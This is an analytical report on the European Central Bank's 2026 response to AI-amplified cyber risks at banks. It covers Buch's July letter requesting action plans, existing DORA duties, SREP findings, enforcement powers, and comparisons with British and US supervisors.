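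Other officials used stronger language. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, said in June that Mythos-class AI "can be used to destroy the financial system" (The Next Web, 2026). Andrew Bailey, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, told G20 finance ministers that AI changed the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks. *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 31 August that Bailey ranked such attacks above every other threat to stability. By 20 November, Lagarde was calling AI-amplified cyber threats her biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (EconoTimes, 2026).

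These statements show that concern had spread well beyond bank supervisors, but they are weak evidence of how likely a crisis is. Georgieva described what the technology could do, and Bailey and Lagarde said what worried them most. An official can reasonably worry most about an event with a 1% chance of happening if it would do enough damage.

The ECB's figures on attacks are not enough to show whether an attack on banks could become a financial crisis. Wendelborn and colleagues used the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, which records publicly reported attacks that have a political dimension or involve critical infrastructure. It leaves out many ransomware attacks by criminals who only want money, which are among the attacks banks have most reason to fear. The repository also broadened its criteria in February 2023, which may explain part of the increase in recorded attacks since then,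 and recent attacks are often added late. To estimate the risk of a crisis, the authorities would need to know how often attacks disrupt several banks at once, how long the disruption lasts, and which suppliers those banks share.

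## Whether existing rules are enough: the July letter and the action plans

The letter that Elderson had promised went to the chief executives of significant institutions on 7 July 2026. Buch asked each bank to send the ECB a plan against AI-enabled attacks by 31 October, but she announced no new rules. EU law already required much of what she wanted, but the ECB's yearly review found in November that nearly all the banks had weaknesses in this area. Pressure from supervisors may be enough to fix weaknesses inside a bank, though it does much less about flaws in software that hundreds of banks share.

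### What Buch asked for

Buch mentioned neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Anthropic. She described "a long-term shift in the threat landscape" that did not depend on any single tool. In her view, the new models greatly increase the speed and scale of familiar risks but bring no entirely new ones. If that is right, the existing rules already cover the problem, and a bank can't put off the work until lawmakers write new ones. This view also kept the letter from going out of date quickly, which mattered because Anthropic had released a successor to Mythos Preview a month earlier.

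Buch also didn't discuss banks' lack of access to the best models, although it had dominated the debate in May. She was more cautious about AI tools than Elderson, who had told banks to search for flaws with whatever they had. She wrote that banks could add such tools to their scanning "where appropriate", after thoroughly assessing the benefits and risks and with people overseeing the work.

Each plan was supposed to set out specific measures, with funding, responsible staff and deadlines. In the short term, Buch wanted banks to patch faster and on a larger scale, improve their monitoring, and check that their suppliers could cope. Banks were to start with systems that outsiders can reach. The structural measures, which take longer, include building several layers of defence, replacing outdated technology, and getting better at recovering from an attack.

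An annex divides all this into six areas that every plan should cover. The table compares some of Buch's suggestions with duties banks already had under DORA or a 2024 Commission regulation that fills in its details.

| Focus area | Some of Buch's suggestions | What the law already required |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed systems | List all software, including open-source components; keep few machines reachable from the internet | An up-to-date inventory of IT assets |
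| Patching | Scan important systems first; prepare for more frequent and larger batches of patches | Weekly automated scans of systems behind critical functions; deadlines for patches, which the bank sets itself |
| Monitoring | Watch access logs and network traffic more closely | Ways to detect unusual activity promptly |
| Governance, staff and suppliers | Check that budgets and staffing allow faster patching; ask whether suppliers are ready for it | Management's final responsibility for IT risk, including in outsourced services |
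| Layered defences and modern systems | Divide networks into segments; replace unsupported technology or protect it better | A yearly risk assessment of old systems |
| Recovery and information sharing | Rehearse very fast attacks, zero-day break-ins and cloud failures; exchange information securely | Yearly tests of recovery plans; sharing is voluntary |

Buch offered the specific actions only "for consideration". A bank had to address all six areas but could choose other measures that suited it better, just as it can with the good practices in the ECB's guides.

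Buch's suggestion about risk limits may change the most inside a bank. She wanted management bodies to review these limits and include measures such as how often the bank patches. A board could, for example, require staff to install critical patches on internet-facing machines within three days and report every exception to the board. The head of security would then have the board's backing when another department refuses to take a service offline.

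Buch also suggested that banks consider whether their lending policies reflect the new risks, presumably because a company that suffers a serious attack may be unable to repay its loan. She announced a separate letter on quantum computers, which could eventually break the encryption banks use now.

### The deadline and the relief

Banks had 116 days, until 31 October, to write their plans, but that deadline did not apply to repairs. Buch expected "immediate and proactive measures", and she wanted banks to deal without delay with IT weaknesses that supervisors had already found. A plan that commits money also needs the board's approval, so if Buch had asked for plans within two weeks, she would probably have received many promises that nobody had budgeted for. These reasons help explain a deadline that looks slow for a danger Elderson had called urgent in May, especially as attacks by people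 using AI agents began to rise in September, before the plans were due.

Buch moved the yearly IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 to free up specialists. This was less than AFME, the banking lobby, had requested in May. Buch offered to consider changes to inspections case by case and did not mention penetration tests.

She was also willing to consider giving banks more time for some older repairs, especially those that fall outside the six areas and would tie up IT risk staff. For instance, a bank might get longer to improve its data reporting if it needs the same people for patching. But it couldn't expect extra time to fix a security flaw that inspectors had found two years ago.

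Because of the postponement, ECB supervisors had to compare the banks' plans without that year's answers to the standard questionnaire. This made comparison harder, since each bank writes its plan in its own way. The postponement still seems reasonable, because a security team that spends September filling in forms has less time for repairs.

### What the ECB can enforce

Buch's letter created no legal duties, so EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026) was misleading in calling it a "directive", which in the EU is a kind of law. She was "calling on" banks to assess the threat and write a plan, in line with what DORA already required. A bank would still gain little by refusing to answer, because the ECB has the legal power to demand any information it needs for supervision.

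Fast patching is hard to enforce. The 2024 Commission regulation requires a bank to set deadlines for installing patches and to have a procedure for when it misses them, but it sets no maximum number of days. If the bank with the payslip server allowed itself 30 days and always met that deadline, it would comply with the wording of the rule, even though an attacker with a fast exploit would have nearly a month to use the flaw. The ECB could reply that DORA requires a bank's defences to match its risks, and that 30 days is now too long. That is a good argument, but it depends on a judgement about one bank's systems, which the bank can dispute.

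The Joint Supervisory Team would normally discuss the plan with the bank first. If the bank does too little, the team can propose a worse SREP score or a "qualitative measure", an instruction to fix a particular weakness. The ECB can also issue a legally binding decision. The 2013 EU regulation that made it a supervisor allows it to order a bank to reduce the risk in its systems, restrict part of its business, make it hold more capital or remove members of its management.

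The promised comparison of the plans could lead to such decisions. The ECB (2025) reported in its results for the previous year's SREP that it had used legally binding measures against severe weaknesses found in inspections and "horizontal analyses". A horizontal analysis examines the same subject at many banks, and Buch used the same term for the comparison. She presented it as a way to help banks learn from each other, but a supervisor who compares roughly 110 plans will also notice which ones are poor.

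A bank that ignores a binding decision risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, for at most six months. For a bank with a turnover of €10 billion a year, that comes to about €1.4 million a day, or roughly €250 million over six months. For some breaches the ECB can instead impose a single fine of up to 10% of yearly turnover. Actual fines have been much smaller. For example, the ECB fined the Spanish bank Abanca €3.145 million for reporting a 2019 cyberattack late.

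Extra capital absorbs losses but doesn't repair systems, so its main use against slow patching is to make delay expensive. The ECB doesn't seem to have used it widely for this purpose in 2026. According to trend.at's *EZB* (2026), a story from the Austrian news agency APA, the average requirement and guidance for banks' highest-quality capital rose only from 11.2% to 11.3% of risk-weighted assets.

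### Where the banks started from

The 2024 cyber resilience stress test, the best-known check of banks' defences, examined how banks would respond to and recover from a successful attack, not how well they keep attackers out. The ECB told them to assume that all their preventive measures had failed and that the attack had damaged the databases of their core systems. A bank could therefore do well on the test even if it took two months to install a patch.

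The test is also two years old, and its scenario didn't involve attackers who can build an exploit within hours. It remains useful for the findings that banks haven't yet dealt with. Elderson said in June that a little over a quarter of the findings were still open, and Buch named the test in her letter as one source of the open findings that banks should address without delay.

The newest evidence comes from the 2026 SREP, which the ECB published on 19 November. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported deficiencies at 92% of lenders. According to an Italian news article, *Sicurezza informatica banche* (2026), this is the share of 108 banks with shortcomings in digital security, outside suppliers or IT controls, so about 99 banks had them.

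The 92% figure includes every bank with at least one shortcoming in any of these areas, so it sounds worse than it is. A large bank has thousands of systems and dozens of important suppliers, and a careful supervisor will nearly always find something to improve. The figure also doesn't measure how serious the shortcomings are.

Walker also reported that nearly three-quarters of the banks received poor scores. This is more worrying, because supervisors consider how serious a weakness is when they set SREP scores, which run from 1 (the best) to 4. The poor scores were presumably for operational and IT risk rather than for the banks as a whole, since the average overall score in the previous year's review was 2.5. Operational and IT risk had already scored worst in that review.

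*Sicurezza informatica banche* suggests that many banks are still far from fully complying with DORA. That may be true, but the 92% figure doesn't prove it, because supervisors can criticise a legal practice and a bank can break a rule in a minor way. The article also reports that the ECB wants banks to invest adequately and continuously over several years, which fits Buch's description of a lasting change.

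The ECB's response looks mild compared with these numbers. It imposed new qualitative measures on 78 banks in 2026, trend.at reported, and the number of new measures fell by about half from the year before. Operational risk accounted for 12% of the new measures, compared with 33% for credit risk and 24% for internal governance. If both sets of figures cover the same 108 banks, at least 21 banks with IT shortcomings received no new measure of any kind.

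There are harmless explanations for this. Many banks were probably still working through measures from earlier years, and ordering them to fix the same problems again wouldn't speed up the repairs. The ECB also said it was giving priority to serious weaknesses and would turn to enforcement if banks left severe defects unrepaired. But given the figures, it is hard to argue that supervisors had already used all their powers under existing rules.

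The review can't show whether the July letter worked. Banks had until 31 October to send their plans, and the ECB published the SREP results less than three weeks later. The 92% is best read as describing where banks stood before they had begun most of the work in their plans.

### Is it enough to apply the rules faster?

The ECB thinks that the existing framework is right and that banks must apply it faster. Buch wrote that DORA's requirements "remain highly relevant and valid". Banco de España leaned toward the same view in the spring, though it also wanted access to the models. In a joint statement, the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets called for risk-based supervision that is consistent across the financial sector, according to PwC Plus' *EBA, EIOPA and ESMA call for enhanced governance and consistent supervision* (2026). That is mostly a request to apply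 current rules more evenly.

There is a good practical argument for this position. DORA first applied more than four years after the Commission proposed it, and attackers' tools now change within months. A law that named Mythos Preview, or set a fixed number of days for patches, would probably be outdated before it took effect. There was also little support for more regulation. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a meeting with euro-area finance ministers on 9 November, welcomed plans to streamline banking rules as long as banks stayed resilient.

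The SREP findings partly support the ECB, because nearly all banks fall short under rules that have applied since January 2025, and a stricter rule would mainly add another requirement they don't meet. The more obvious remedy is for supervisors to enforce the existing rules, so it is awkward for the ECB that only a small share of new measures concern operational risk.

In his commentary for Bocconi University, Angeloni objects that banks need to test their systems as well as describe how they will protect them. His one-off exercise with Mythos would provide such a test. Two banks could send the ECB equally good plans even though one of them has a forgotten password on its payslip server. The exercise would probably find the password, which someone reading the plans would miss.

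DORA's penetration tests are also realistic, but banks subject to them are generally tested only once every three years. A bank last tested in 2024 has never faced testers with a Mythos-class model. Supervisors can ask for more frequent tests, so Angeloni's exercise might not need a new law. The exercise would require access to the model, which the ECB can't provide, and many of the same specialists Buch was trying to free for repairs.

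The comparison that Buch promised is a milder version of his idea, and it has the same drawback if banks expect frank plans to lower their SREP scores. She didn't say whether the plans would affect the scores. The ECB could reduce the drawback by announcing that it will hold a missing or unrealistic plan against a bank, but not a weakness that the bank itself reported and is repairing on time.

Better supervision of individual banks does less to address the ESRB's point that no bank can fix problems at shared suppliers on its own. According to EconoTimes, the ECB found that outside providers were involved in about 20% of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks. This suggests that a bank's own systems deserve most of its attention, but a count of incidents understates the danger from suppliers that many banks share.

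DORA's oversight of critical providers covers part of this, but it hardly applies to the volunteers who maintain open-source software. They have no contract with the banks that use their work, and supervisors can't fine them for delays.

Banks won't solve this on their own. Suppose that the payslip component is open source, that a thorough overhaul would cost €200,000, and that it would spare each of 60 banks an expected loss of €20,000. No bank would pay for the overhaul alone, because it would cost ten times what that bank would gain. Together the banks would gain €1.2 million, six times the cost. Somebody has to organise the payment, and asking each bank by letter to manage its own risks doesn't do that.

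The EU took a step in this direction on the day of Buch's letter, when the European Commission published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan* announced a campaign to help maintainers fix the most critical vulnerabilities in important open-source projects. Virkkunen also wanted critical sectors to adopt existing AI tools quickly and Europe to build its own AI-powered cyber defences.

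The campaign is probably a better response to the ESRB than any new duty for banks. Anthropic's scans had already produced far more reports than volunteers could handle, so maintainers needed people and money more than another list of flaws. The campaign's value will depend on how much money reaches them and how soon.

The ECB is probably right that existing rules are enough for a bank's own systems, because it can turn a general duty into a binding order for a particular bank. The rules are weakest when the flaw is in something the bank doesn't own or control.

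### Britain and the United States

In May, about two months before Buch's letter, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the British Treasury published a joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience. In June the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, in which British authorities and financial firms work together, published guidance for firms. Buch listed both documents among international guidelines at the end of her letter, so the ECB evidently didn't see its approach as a rival to the British one.

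A public statement can reach insurers, investment firms and small banks that never received a letter from the ECB, but on its own it doesn't give supervisors a plan from each bank to compare and follow up on.

The underlying British rules also differ somewhat from DORA. Since March 2025, banks have had to show that they can keep disruption to each important service within a limit they set themselves, such as the longest time that payments may be down. DORA prescribes more of the methods, such as weekly scans. The British approach lets a bank decide how to balance fast patching against the risk of an outage, and disruption from either a patch or an attack counts towards the same limit. But the limit may not cover a data theft that interrupts no service.

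British regulators warned firms again in November. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that HSBC's technology teams would set aside non-mandatory system changes because of security warnings about AI and about threats to encryption. Buch's relief rests on the same reasoning, that specialists can do more repairs if the bank gives up something else.

US regulators called for timely patching in May but had set no formal expectations by the end of that month. They do not appear to have published an equivalent of the ECB's letter since. American supervisors keep most of their dealings with banks confidential, so they may well have asked for similar plans in private. Buch's list also includes a joint statement by the cybersecurity agencies of the US and its "Five Eyes" intelligence partners.

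American banks needed a letter less to prompt them to act. Several had access to Mythos Preview, and a list of a bank's own flaws is probably more persuasive than a supervisor's general warning. The November outages suggest that American banks would also have benefited from more guidance on how to patch quickly without interrupting services.

### The review of the plans

The plans reached the Joint Supervisory Teams at the end of October, during the wave of newly disclosed flaws. In its overview of 9 November, the ECB wrote that it was assessing them to find areas for improvement and would share good practices with the industry.

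A month later, on 7 December, Buch said the ECB was still assessing the banks' submissions and planned to share its findings with them, according to EconoTimes. The banks were waiting to hear whether their plans met the ECB's expectations. The ECB does not appear to have published how many banks met the deadline, how quickly they promised to patch, or when it would respond.
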